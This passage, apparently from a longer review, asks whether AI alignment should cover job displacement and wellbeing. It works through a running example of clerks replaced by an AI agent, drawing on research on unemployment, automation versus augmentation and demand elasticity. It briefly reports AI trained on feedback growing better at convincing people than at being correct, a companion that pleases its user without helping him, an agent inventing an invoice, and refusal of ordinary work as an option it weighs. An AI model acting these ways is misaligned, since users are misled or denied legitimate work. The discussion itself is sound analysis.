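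People's motives made only a small difference to their answers. The typical worker who loved the work wanted 80% of their salary to leave, and the typical worker who was there for the money wanted 70%. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and other differences, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six when also accounting for people who refused every offer. On a $50,000 salary, that is $1,000 to $3,000 a year. People may value the purpose of their work less than they say, or they may find it hard to put a price on.

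The wording of the offer matters at least as much. In a 2017 European survey described in Monash University's *Guaranteed basic income from the perspective of self‐determination theory*, only 3% of people said they would quit without looking for another job if they received a basic income, but 53% expected other people to quit, so some of these predictions must be wrong. A basic income goes to people whether or not they work, so anyone who quits loses a wage, whereas Jacobs offered money only to people who left. The two surveys are therefore less contradictory than they look, but neither reliably predicts how many people would stop working, because hardly anyone has faced such a choice and it is difficult to imagine what years without work would be like.

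A survey like Jacobs's can show who is most attached to work, and that this attachment is not limited to the well paid. It is less good at explaining why people want jobs. In a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, reported by Time (2026), 52% would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% in one with guaranteed income. The researcher Gina Neff's explanation was that people trust work to help them get ahead more than they trust an AI economy to provide a good and stable income. Someone can want a guaranteed job for that reason and still dislike working. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, only 26.6% of people said that their own job was good by their own definition.

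### People who already live without ordinary jobs

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on five groups whose situations partly resemble that of people displaced by AI: unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners, spouses who depend on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states, where governments long gave most citizens undemanding public jobs. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, selected studies by judgement and do not claim to have covered everything. None of the groups is a close match, but comparing them helps to separate the effects of income, choice and social approval. An unemployed person, for example, tends to be short of money, did not choose to be out of work and is expected to find some, whereas a retiree usually has a pension, chose to stop working and has other people's approval.

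Unemployment makes people less satisfied with their lives and damages their mental health. Part of the association between unemployment and poor wellbeing arises because people who are already ill or unhappy are more likely to lose their jobs. But when a whole plant closes, healthy and contented workers lose their jobs too, and studies of closures and mass layoffs still find the harm. In a Danish study, job loss through plant closures raised mortality by 79% in the first year and by 11% twenty years later. If two in every 1,000 of these workers would normally die in a year, a 79% increase would mean about one extra death for every 16 firms that each dismissed 40 people. This is compatible with Ruhm's finding that total deaths fall in recessions, because most people keep their jobs.

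Unemployed people have more time for things they enjoy, and some research finds that their average day-to-day mood is about the same as that of people with jobs. But they rate their lives as a whole much lower. A strict hedonist might therefore think that unemployment harms people mainly through ill health, while someone who thinks wellbeing includes fulfilled desires or a sense of purpose will think the harm is greater.

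**Income.** Lost income accounts for much of the harm. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the best predictor of how they were doing. Status, daily structure and a sense of shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets but also different attitudes to work. Savings protected the Americans but not the Europeans. Within the United States, more generous unemployment benefits reduced the effect of job loss on suicide risk.

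The result on social contact is a problem for Jonker's view that work teaches people to cooperate. According to Chan and colleagues, unemployed people do not necessarily see less of their friends and family, and those who drop out of clubs and outings seem to do so largely because they cannot afford them. But Jonker was mainly concerned with contact between strangers who have little in common. Some research suggests that unemployed people mix mostly with others who are out of work, which is the sort of narrowing of social contact he had in mind.

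**Choice.** More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that about 70% felt much the same throughout, about 25% felt worse for a while and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved. The 20% to 30% of retirees who say they had no choice about retiring do much worse, and their experience looks more like unemployment. This difference remains after researchers adjust for health and income, though they can't do so perfectly, and ill health is a common reason people have to retire.

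Mothers show a similar pattern. In one study, how well they were doing depended less on whether they had a job than on whether that was what they wanted. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worse than every other group, including those who would rather have been at home but worked because they needed the money.

Lottery winners have as much choice as anyone about whether to work, and in American and Swedish studies between 85% and 89% of them kept working. Many of the Swedish winners took unpaid leave or cut their hours. Chan and colleagues regard the winners' decision to keep working as a sign that work has non-financial value. The evidence is not quite so direct, because winners may also keep working for the salary, and the average Swedish prize of just under $400,000 would not support most people for life. But in one American study, the winners who kept working had won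 $5.2 million on average, enough that few people would still need a salary.

A person can also choose an arrangement and later find that she cannot leave it. If she relies on somebody else for money, she has enough only as long as they are willing to provide it. Women have often given up paid work to raise children, and those who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men. Gulf citizens in state jobs reported high wellbeing, but after the oil price fell in the 2010s, their governments cut subsidies and often repressed protests.

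**Social norms.** Some studies follow unemployed people into retirement. In Germany, their life satisfaction rose when they retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed the early retirement age. Chan and colleagues conclude that much of what hurts unemployed people is the expectation that they should be working. Pensioners may also be relieved that they no longer have to apply for jobs and be rejected.

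If expectations cause part of the harm, losing a job may hurt less when many other people have lost theirs. In a British study, unemployment did less psychological damage to people whose partners were also out of work or who lived where unemployment was common. The displacement measured so far is scattered, so those affected can expect little of this protection. Mass displacement would not make them safe either, because job loss seems to raise mortality more where local unemployment is high.

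Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income on its own would fall well short of what displaced people need. Their review included no trials of basic income, so they are inferring this from why unemployment hurts people. The inference is reasonable, but their evidence doesn't show that everyone needs a job either. Among older adults, an hour or two of volunteering a week is enough for measurable benefits, and the unemployed Germans who became pensioners felt better without getting more money or a job. Public jobs can also help. Young men who took part in the Civilian Conservation Corps, an American work programme of the 1930s, lived about a year longer as a result and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

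Research on AI itself has added little so far. In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and wellbeing from before 2025. More than half were conceptual, and hardly any covered how people felt about their lives.

### What the clerks lose besides money

The clerks have found other work, so most of this evidence applies to them only weakly. Their days still have a structure, and nobody thinks they ought to be doing something else. Losing their jobs may still have done them some lasting harm. A German study found that people who had been unemployed were less satisfied for at least five years after they found new jobs, though an American study using the same methods did not find this lasting effect. The clerks have certainly lost $15,000 a year each, as well as any say in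 the matter.

In the earlier welfare calculation, a payment of $15,000 put the clerks back where they started, and at $16,000 they all preferred to be replaced. That is true only if, pay aside, the old job was worth at most $1,000 a year more to them than the new one. A clerk who had spent twenty years becoming the person everybody asked about the awkward accounts might put the figure much higher. The firm could compensate for much of this loss, because it saves $30,000 a year on each post and has $15,000 left after making up the lost wages. But it could not persuade most people to give up work altogether. The full $30,000 is 60% of a clerk's old salary, which was the lowest offer in Jacobs's survey, and fewer than half of his respondents would leave for that.

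If choice matters as much as Chan and colleagues think, the firm could do some good by asking for volunteers first. A 63-year-old clerk might gladly retire early. Suppose 20 clerks accept a package and go at once, and the other 20 leave voluntarily at an even rate over four years. Apart from the packages, waiting for the second group to leave costs the firm $1.2 million, one year's full saving. Nobody has to leave against their will. But the firm also hires no new clerks in those four years, so some of the loss passes to young people looking for a first job. That is roughly the pattern in the payroll data, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that unemployment in youth does especially severe and lasting harm.

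These figures are relevant to how urgent displacement is, but they can't settle what "alignment" should mean. Even if economists proved that AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, Christiano could still say that the agents concerned were trying to do what their operators wanted. Korinek and Balwit would have just as much reason to count uncompensated losses against a system that did cause them if AI turned out to be responsible for none of the missing jobs. The figures matter most to those who fear that people will lose their influence when nobody needs their labour, because that fear depends on far more displacement than anyone has yet measured.

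The evidence on wellbeing is more useful to people who judge alignment by results, because it gives them a better measure than income alone. Income leaves out whether people had a choice, which seems to make a large difference to how they fare. But this is as true of a plant closure in Denmark as of an AI agent. Someone who thinks the clerks' loss is the firm's responsibility rather than a fault in the agent can accept all this evidence and conclude that the firm owes the clerks more than their wages.

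## Whether the design of AI systems can change the effect on jobs

A firm can only buy the AI that developers sell. If developers could build a system that did the clerks' work as cheaply while keeping the clerks in useful jobs, the clerks' loss would result partly from design, and it would make sense to call it an alignment problem. If every useful design put the same people out of work, only employers, markets and governments could change the outcome. The other two cases are less doubtful, since an engineer can slow the warehouse system down and a developer can train the companion on something better than ratings.

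In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) think people accept too readily that developers have no control over AI's effect on jobs. People find it unacceptable when an AI system treats someone unfairly, but they tend to see job losses from AI as an inevitable effect of progress that leaves workers to retrain and taxpayers to pay for benefits. Klinova and Korinek compare displacement to carbon emissions. A company that pays no carbon tax still has some duty to pollute less, and they think a developer has a similar duty to consider whose work its product will replace. But a duty to pollute less assumes that the company has a cleaner way to operate, and it is less clear that developers have a comparable alternative.

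### AI that complements workers

The economist Brynjolfsson makes the best-known argument that the design of AI systems can change their effect on jobs, in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He distinguishes *automation*, in which machines take over what people already do, from *augmentation*, in which machines help people do things they could not do before. Both can make a society richer, but automation weakens workers' bargaining power, because a worker whose abilities a machine copies is easy to replace. With augmentation, an employer still needs the worker, and will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. The trap in the title is a society in which most people are replaceable and have no power to improve their position.

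Brynjolfsson also thinks automation is less valuable in the long run than augmenting workers. He imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece built machines to do all the work of the time, such as herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their medicine would have been no better. Most of what people have gained since then came from new goods and services, not cheaper versions of old ones. But the example assumes that the machines can only do existing tasks. A machine that could also do the work of inventors might have given the Greeks modern medicine without employing anybody.

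Brynjolfsson argues that firms pass up augmentation, despite its value, because three groups have reasons to prefer automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the goal is achievable. Managers see wages as their largest cost, and can put a machine into an existing job without reorganising anything else. Politicians have taxed income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

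*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) uses three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance to illustrate how much design might matter. The first guides untrained people through each repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for trained mechanics. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults and learn faster. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone yet knows how to do. An airline might want any of these, but the first would lower mechanics' pay and the third would probably raise it.

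Skill commands high pay only if employers need it and few people have it. An American school crossing guard earns about $40,000 and an air traffic controller about $145,000. Both work to prevent collisions, but almost anybody can learn the crossing guard's job in a few days. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore regard only one of their five kinds of technology as clearly good for workers, the kind that creates new tasks requiring new expertise. They consider the effect of tools that only make people faster at their existing tasks ambiguous.

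The real examples are more modest than the imaginary ones. Engineers using a tool from the company Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time, but there are no data on their wages. The evidence is better for a Chinese delivery platform that gave couriers with impaired hearing a program to convert speech to text and back, so that they could phone customers. Their customer reviews had been worse than other couriers', and the program closed the gap. This design choice clearly helped workers, but it removed a particular obstacle and would be hard to repeat for clerks.

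The economist Joshua Gans objects that the definition of "pro-worker" contains two requirements that can conflict. AI must expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Schools made reading and writing less scarce, yet people don't consider schools bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that tools which spread expertise create both winners and losers. But a conscientious developer still has to choose which workers to help. An assistant that enabled anyone to handle difficult accounts would help someone looking for a first clerical job, but it would also lower the value of expertise that another clerk had spent twenty years acquiring.

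### What workers want automated

One way to make the choice is to ask workers. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks done on computers. Participants first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their jobs, then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task for them completely. For 46.1% of tasks, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above the midpoint, and several workers said they wanted help with tedious organising but not with creating anything.

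Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts which of these tasks AI could already do. The study's "red light" zone contains tasks that AI can do but workers would rather keep. When the researchers matched start-ups from the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks, 41% of the matches were either in this zone or among tasks that workers did not want automated and AI could not yet do well. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the zones, so it seems more likely that the start-ups were not taking workers' wishes into account at all than that they were working against them.

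Workers also tended to want more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose an equal partnership with AI. AI has improved a great deal since the experts gave their ratings in early 2025, so they would probably think less human involvement is necessary now, and the disagreement has probably grown.

A developer could use these results to build AI that people would be happier to work with, but that would not necessarily protect their jobs. Suppose all 40 clerks dislike the same third of their work and would gladly hand it over. Each clerk's wish is reasonable, but if AI takes over that work for all of them and there is nothing else for them to do, the firm will need only 27 clerks.

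Records of how people use AI have a similar limitation. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, or is learning or checking something. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), augmentation made up 52% of work on the Claude website in the January 2026 report, down from 57% a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) found in its March report that this share had risen slightly. Businesses that build Claude into their own software automate much more, and Anthropic classed 77% of their use as automation in September 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but they were still far more likely than people chatting with Claude to hand over whole tasks, including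 customer service.

The categories "automating" and "augmenting" describe how someone works with Claude, not what happens to anyone's job. A translator who has Claude translate a document and uses the time saved to find new clients counts as automating. A clerk who works through every account with Claude counts as augmenting, even if 27 clerks now do the work of 40. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) criticises the distinction as vague and little tested. That goes too far, since employment among young workers has fallen mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. But this pattern may have more to do with which tasks are easy to hand over than with developers' decisions.

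In its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 people's use of Claude to their survey answers. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay, job security and prospects of finding new work. More than half of all respondents hoped for an economy in which people collaborated with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts. All of them used Claude regularly, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so their optimism is not much evidence about clerks. Even these users worried more about their junior colleagues' jobs than about their own.

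### How a good assistant can cost jobs

Whether an assistant leads to fewer jobs depends on how much demand grows when the work becomes cheaper. Let *g* be the factor by which AI raises each clerk's output, so *g* = 1.5 means 50% more. Suppose the price of the service falls in proportion, to 1/*g* of what it was. The *elasticity* of demand, *e*, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales then grow by a factor of *g*^*e*. Since each clerk now produces *g* times as much, a firm that started with 40 clerks needs 40 × *g*^(*e*−1).

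| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Clerks needed if *g* = 1.5 | Clerks needed if *g* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 |

The same assistant could therefore eliminate 13 jobs or create 20. For this reason, Klinova and Korinek warn that AI that augments workers can still displace them. If *e* is below 1, improving the assistant displaces more workers.

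Jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, but Brynjolfsson notes that demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Klinova and Korinek, by contrast, expect driverless grocery delivery to make little difference to how much food people buy, because people can only eat so much. Engineers can't change how demand responds in either case by designing the machine with more concern for workers.

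Clerks are usually in a worse position than the table suggests, because customers don't buy clerical work directly. Suppose the clerks' wages are a tenth of the cost of what the firm sells. Raising their output by half lowers the firm's costs by only about 3.3%. Even with an elasticity of 2, sales rise by about 7%, and the firm needs 29 clerks, not 60. The elasticity would have to be about 12 for the firm to need all 40. Customers might respond that strongly if the firm were undercutting its rivals, but then the rivals would need fewer clerks.

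The assistant also has to compete with the agent that can do the job alone. Even if the assistant is free and raises a clerk's output by half, the firm pays $50,000 for one and a half posts' worth of work, or about $33,000 a post. The agent costs $20,000. On cost alone, the firm would prefer assisted clerks only if the assistant made each of them at least two and a half times as productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, that productivity gain would leave jobs for 25 of the clerks.

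The case for designing AI to work with people is stronger if they can do something together that AI can't do alone, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues emphasize new tasks. They expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because a system that works automatically has to be nearly faultless, while a tool such as a stethoscope only has to help the person using it. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing models that could work on their own for hours. In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the American economy in 2030, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles economic growth. Knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only in the scenarios with unprecedented growth. How long designers can rely on people having something to add may therefore depend on how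 fast AI improves.

### The same model for different employers

A general-purpose model can support either kind of use. A developer may sell access to one firm that wants to help its clerks and another that wants to replace them, and may not know which is which. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that advises cleaners on tasks such as removing a grease stain and checks the results with a camera, with Amazon's Flex app, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same, and conclude that the difference is "intention rather than technology". They can't predict whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too. The warehouse managers could be similarly tempted by any system that had enough data on their workers' movements to protect their backs.

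People use AI models through products, and a product's design may affect how much they delegate. Anthropic rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and finds more autonomy in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, than in its chat and office products. When people write a blog post with Claude, the typical conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products, but only one instruction in Claude Code. The difference in autonomy remains when the model is the same, so Anthropic infers that the product probably matters more than the model. That would give developers some influence over how much people delegate, though people may also open Claude Code because they already want to delegate.

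Employers then decide what to do with the time AI saves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Few people could have more influence over the design of Claude than Anthropic's own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees there produced more as they adopted new AI tools, while junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. A smaller share need not mean fewer junior jobs at a growing company, but it suggests that AI can make experienced people more productive and still leave fewer openings for beginners.

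An employer that can't get what it wants from one developer can also try another. If the maker of the clerks' agent withdrew it, a rival could charge twice as much, $40,000 a post, and the firm would still save $400,000 a year by replacing all 40 clerks. Withdrawing the agent would therefore help the clerks only until another developer offered one for less than $50,000 a post. Even that might be worth something, since a year's delay would save the clerks $600,000 in wages in total.

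Developers probably have more influence as a group than individually. If most of them put their money and talent into tools that created new tasks for workers, a cheap replacement for clerks might arrive years later than it otherwise would. Acemoglu and colleagues give reasons why the market may not lead developers to do this. Workers whose knowledge is essential can demand a share of a firm's profits, so managers may prefer technology that makes those workers replaceable, even if the firm produces less. For example, shareholders would gain from a machine that reduced a firm's total income from $10 million to $9.5 million but raised their part from $4 million to $5 million. Developers who sell to such managers will build this kind of technology.

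Critics doubt that anyone could steer technology well enough to improve its effects on jobs. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that no policy plan can determine these effects, which depend on millions of business decisions. Gans thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and finds it hard to see how Acemoglu and colleagues' remedies connect to their diagnosis. Klinova and Korinek accept that the effects are uncertain, especially for basic research with many possible uses, but say developers should still think about them.

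They propose seven questions for developers to ask about a new system, covering whom it displaces, whom it gives work to, how demand, suppliers, competitors and related businesses respond, and what happens to wages. Applying these questions to customer-service chatbots suggests that many service workers lose jobs and a smaller number of engineers and salespeople gain them, often in different places. The questions can help a developer decide which product to build, but they are less useful to one whose model will do customer service, tutoring and medical research, depending on who pays for it.

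### What the agent could do

The clerks' agent is already built, but it could still behave differently by refusing the work, warning the firm or suggesting another arrangement.

Brynjolfsson, Klinova and Korinek, and Acemoglu and colleagues all address their advice to people such as developers, managers and legislators, and do not argue that a model should refuse to replace anyone. Korinek and Balwit come closer by proposing that some social norms should apply directly to AI systems, but they also think a system that displaces some workers may be worth using. Refusal would also be hard to carry out. An agent that processes invoices could not tell from an invoice whether a clerk used to process it. If it refused whenever a person might have done the work, it would be useless to a small charity that had never been able to afford a clerk.

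A warning makes more sense if the firm asks an AI model to help plan the change. The model could point out that the clerks know things about the accounts that nobody has written down, or estimate what it would cost to make up their lost pay. Even on Christiano's narrow definition, an aligned assistant would have reason to mention these things. But the firm in this case can already foresee the clerks' loss, so a warning might change nothing.

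Suggesting another arrangement is closest to what Brynjolfsson, and Acemoglu and colleagues, recommend to managers. Suppose the agent takes over all the clerical work, and the model that helped plan the change notices that the firm seldom pursues customers who pay late. If a clerk could recover $60,000 a year in unpaid bills, the firm would gain $10,000 a year by keeping her at her old salary of $50,000. Any competent adviser to the firm should suggest this, whatever its view of the clerks.

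If she could recover only $40,000, the firm would lose money by keeping her at $50,000. But if it paid her $38,000, she would earn more than the $35,000 she could get elsewhere, and the firm would gain $2,000. A model that looked only for the quickest saving would miss this option, but a developer could train it to consider such options. If her new work were worth less than $35,000, the firm would lose money by matching the pay she could get elsewhere. She might accept less to stay with her colleagues. Otherwise, a better suggestion from the model could not save her job, and she would need compensation from the firm or the state.

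## Whether including work and wellbeing makes the field too broad

Most AI safety researchers study misuse, deception by models and the danger that people will lose control of AI. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that this neglects what may be the greatest immediate risk, that people will lose their livelihoods and their say over their own work. They want AI safety to take up the problems of people like the clerks. The field would then have to decide which of AI's many effects on work to include.

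### The call to prioritise work

Hazra and colleagues describe six risks, only some of which are about losing a job. Firms may automate faster than workers can adapt, and the gains may go to the owners of a few AI companies. Workers who cannot predict their earnings may be unable to plan their spending. Poorer countries may come to depend on AI they had no part in making. Students who let AI write their essays may learn less, and writers and artists may have to compete with systems that companies trained on their work without paying them.

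The point about planning comes from economic theory, in which people try to keep their spending steady by saving while they earn and drawing on those savings in retirement. Suppose a clerk of 35 expects to earn $50,000 a year for 30 years and then live for another 20. If we ignore tax and interest, she can spend $30,000 every year. If the agent replaces her after ten years and she then earns $35,000 a year until she retires, she can spend only $22,500 a year for the rest of her life. Had she known this from the start, she could have spent $24,000 a year throughout. Hazra and colleagues expect workers in exposed jobs to save more as a precaution, so even a clerk who keeps her job may live more frugally than she needed to, and a count of displaced workers would not include her.

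They also cite a study of online freelancing in which posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so these figures probably show the effect at its quickest and are a poor guide to what happens to employees.

Hazra and colleagues direct most of their recommendations at legislators. They say governments should expand unemployment insurance and retraining, make AI companies disclose their training data, and require them to watermark what their models produce. They also want workers to take part in lobbying so that the companies don't write the rules. They urge AI researchers to release their data and models openly, and to "address safeguards" against displacement when they build systems that automate work. They don't specify what these safeguards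 would be, and it is hard to think of one for the clerks' agent.

Some of the proposals do give engineers something to work on. One is a method for paying royalties to the people whose work trained a model, based on the *Shapley value* from game theory. Suppose a model trained on one novelist's books would earn $60, a model trained on another's would earn $40, and a model trained on both would earn $80. The first novelist adds $60 if her books are added first and $40 if they are added second, so she gets the average, $50. The second adds $40 or $20 and gets $30. If the clerks' agent had learned the job from their old files, engineers could in principle use the same method to calculate a payment for them. But whether the clerks are owed a payment is a legal question that somebody would have to settle first.

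If Hazra and colleagues are right about these harms, reducing them counts as AI safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI systems. Showing that the field should *prioritise* them is harder, because it would require comparing them with other harms and asking what a safety researcher could do about each. Hazra and colleagues respond to people who would restrict safety to catastrophes by citing the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden takeover from smaller harms that accumulate and weaken a society until it cannot cope. This is a good reason to include work, but Hazra and colleagues end by asking only for additional attention to it. They also describe the view that markets will create new jobs, as they did after the industrial revolution, but don't reply to it directly.

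Their argument about alignment is weaker. They write that researchers should care about the labour market because the field's mission is to create "beneficial and aligned AI systems", but this would persuade only someone who already uses "aligned" in the broad sense. Christiano could accept all their recommendations without changing his definition.

### A word for every bad effect

If a foundation announced a programme of alignment research that covered all six of these risks, it might receive applications from a cryptographer who designs watermarks, a copyright lawyer, an expert on unemployment insurance and a teacher worried about AI-written essays. All of them might do valuable work, but they would share few methods, and one applicant's success would seldom help another. The label "alignment" would not help the foundation choose among them either.

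Edelman and colleagues, who want to widen alignment, warn that "sociotechnical alignment", which includes the institutions around an AI system, could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance on design. Their goal, full-stack alignment, is more exact about how to represent values, but its subject is hardly narrower, since it covers companies, markets and governments as well as AI.

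One can reply that researchers seldom rely on their field's name to guide their work. A broad field can also have narrow specialities. Medicine, for example, includes heart surgery, vaccines and clean water. Yudkowsky originally thought of alignment as a broad field of this kind.

That is fair for a field, but people also call particular systems "aligned", and they need a way to test whether that description is true. Before release, a developer can check whether a model deceives its users, though the check may be unreliable, but not whether the model will put clerks out of work, because that depends on who buys it and how they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written for governments, acknowledges that it is often difficult to predict whether a given system will displace workers, complement them or create new opportunities.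 If "aligned" covered effects on employment, no developer could honestly apply the word to a new model.

The objection has much less force against the companion. Alignment researchers already study *goal misspecification*, in which developers train a system on an imperfect substitute for what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing them that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A companion that learns to please its user without doing him any good fails in much the same way, and knowing how to prevent one failure would help researchers prevent the other. The same is true of a warehouse system that is trained to increase the number of parcels handled when its managers also care about back injuries. Including these cases would require few techniques that the field doesn't already need.

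If the managers know about the injuries and accept them, there may be no research to do. Any competent engineer can cap the pace of work, but nobody with the authority to order a cap wants one. If alignment researchers took responsibility for this case, they would need skills closer to those of a factory inspector.

### Attention, money and expertise

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson told an audience that he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same, but had since learned that the two communities despised each other, like the rival liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thinks the joke exaggerates but has some truth in it. He says people in AI ethics mostly study present problems such as bias, privacy and misinformation, while people in AI safety mostly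 study what happens if AI becomes powerful enough to take control from humanity. Both groups want AI to benefit people, so their hostility needs explaining.

Häggström traces the tension between AI ethics and AI safety mainly to a belief that the two fields are competing for attention and resources. Critics of AI safety complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from other issues. He expected safety researchers to make the same complaint about AI ethics, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He acknowledges that his own work is mostly on the safety side, which may have affected what he noticed.

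The complaint assumes that the amount of attention is fixed, but Häggström points out that it may not be. Suppose 80 people work on takeover and 20 on present harms. If the total cannot grow, 10 more people on takeover means 10 fewer on present harms. But if publicity about takeover attracts 30 newcomers and 10 of them choose present harms, the number working on present harms grows from 20 to 30.

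He describes two early studies that favour the second possibility. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics increased substantially between the spring of 2023, when two open letters about the dangers of advanced AI received enormous publicity, and the end of that year. This is weak evidence about the letters, because GPT-4 came out at the same time and gave people other reasons to think about AI. Friedrich avoided that problem by running an experiment. People who had first read about AI safety concerns were more supportive of addressing the problems that AI ethicists work on, so the public, at least, seems able to worry about both kinds of problem.

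Neither study answers the objection to including work in alignment, because that objection concerns the opposite effect, that attention to jobs might take researchers and money away from preventing a takeover. Voters can care about both problems at once, but a researcher who spends a year on labour markets can't also spend it on detecting deception. Changing the definition of alignment can also move money. If a foundation has $10 million for "alignment", enough for ten teams, and starts counting labour economics as alignment, funding three teams of economists will mean funding three fewer teams working on deception, unless the broader subject attracts new donors.

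Counting effects on work and wellbeing as alignment problems might well bring new researchers and funders into the field. Labour economists were never going to study the inner workings of neural networks, so the field loses no expertise by inviting them in. Trade unions and labour ministries might pay for research on displacement when they would not pay for research on takeover. The danger is greater if machine learning researchers switch to studying work and wellbeing, since they would give up work that few others can do for work that economists do better. A society worried about both displacement and takeover would want more people in total, each working on what they know, and it can get that without calling all of their work alignment.

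For Häggström, an even more important question is whether the danger of extinction is real. If it is a ghost story, as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called it, resources should go elsewhere, but if it is real, AI safety is essential. He argues that it is real because people can probably build machines far better than themselves at whatever taking over the world requires, perhaps quite soon, and such machines may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless people choose those goals with great care. This is a strong argument for having a field of alignment research, but it does not establish that the next researcher would do more good there than anywhere else. That also depends on how many people already work on each problem and how much they are achieving.

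Häggström also proposes that people stop calling one set of problems "near-term" and the other "long-term", since many experts who once expected extremely capable AI in decades now expect it within years. The shorter timeline makes the competition harder to avoid. When takeover seemed decades away, researchers could imagine dealing with AI's effects on jobs first and on human survival later, but they cannot do that if both may come within the same few years.

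### Who may decide how to share out work

If the developer of the clerks' agent required every firm using it to pay each displaced worker $15,000 a year, it would be setting policy on the distribution of income, though many people would admire the decision. Voters disagree about that policy, and they could not vote the developer out. A rival developer might require $5,000 instead, or require firms to keep everyone over 50. Societies normally settle such questions through legislatures, courts and collective bargaining, and nobody has authorized AI developers to settle them instead.

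Critics of the AI industry make the same objection to alignment in general. According to a 2023 article in The Conversation, treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", since technologists should not be the ones deciding which risks and values count. On this view, public debate and democratic institutions should determine the rules. Gathering opinions from a wider range of users, as OpenAI had done, would not be enough if the company still chose the questions.

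The objection is awkward for Hazra and colleagues because they warn against regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the officials meant to regulate them, and object to giving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much influence over AI policy. Much alignment research takes place inside those companies. If alignment came to include the distribution of work, the companies' staff would help answer a question on which Hazra and colleagues want workers and governments to have more say.

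Developers sometimes reply, correctly, that whatever they do affects the distribution of work. For example, an agent that obeys whoever pays for it favours people who can pay. But this doesn't give developers the authority to choose the distribution. A new road unavoidably helps some towns and harms others, which is why most people want a government to decide the route, not the construction company.

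A better reply is that the objection concerns who makes the decision, and developers can do a good deal without making it. They can publish figures on which tasks their customers automate, warn governments about what the next model will be able to do, and build systems that comply with any limits a legislature sets. They can also act where nearly everyone already agrees, which is all that Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment requires. The companion's developer can also ask the user what he wants.

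Leaving the rest to politics is reassuring only if political institutions can handle it. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, argue that people should distinguish the technology from the political and economic system around it. By that distinction, an agent that invents an invoice has a technological fault, while the clerks' loss comes from the system in which the firm employs them. But Sanders and Schneier also think this system is failing. People set up its institutions generations before anyone needed them to manage automated thinking, and reforming them may take too long to keep up with the technology. If a developer leaves the clerks to the state, then, nobody may help them. That risk gives the developer a reason to help the state act sooner, and perhaps to release products more slowly in the meantime, but it still does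 not give the developer a legislature's authority.

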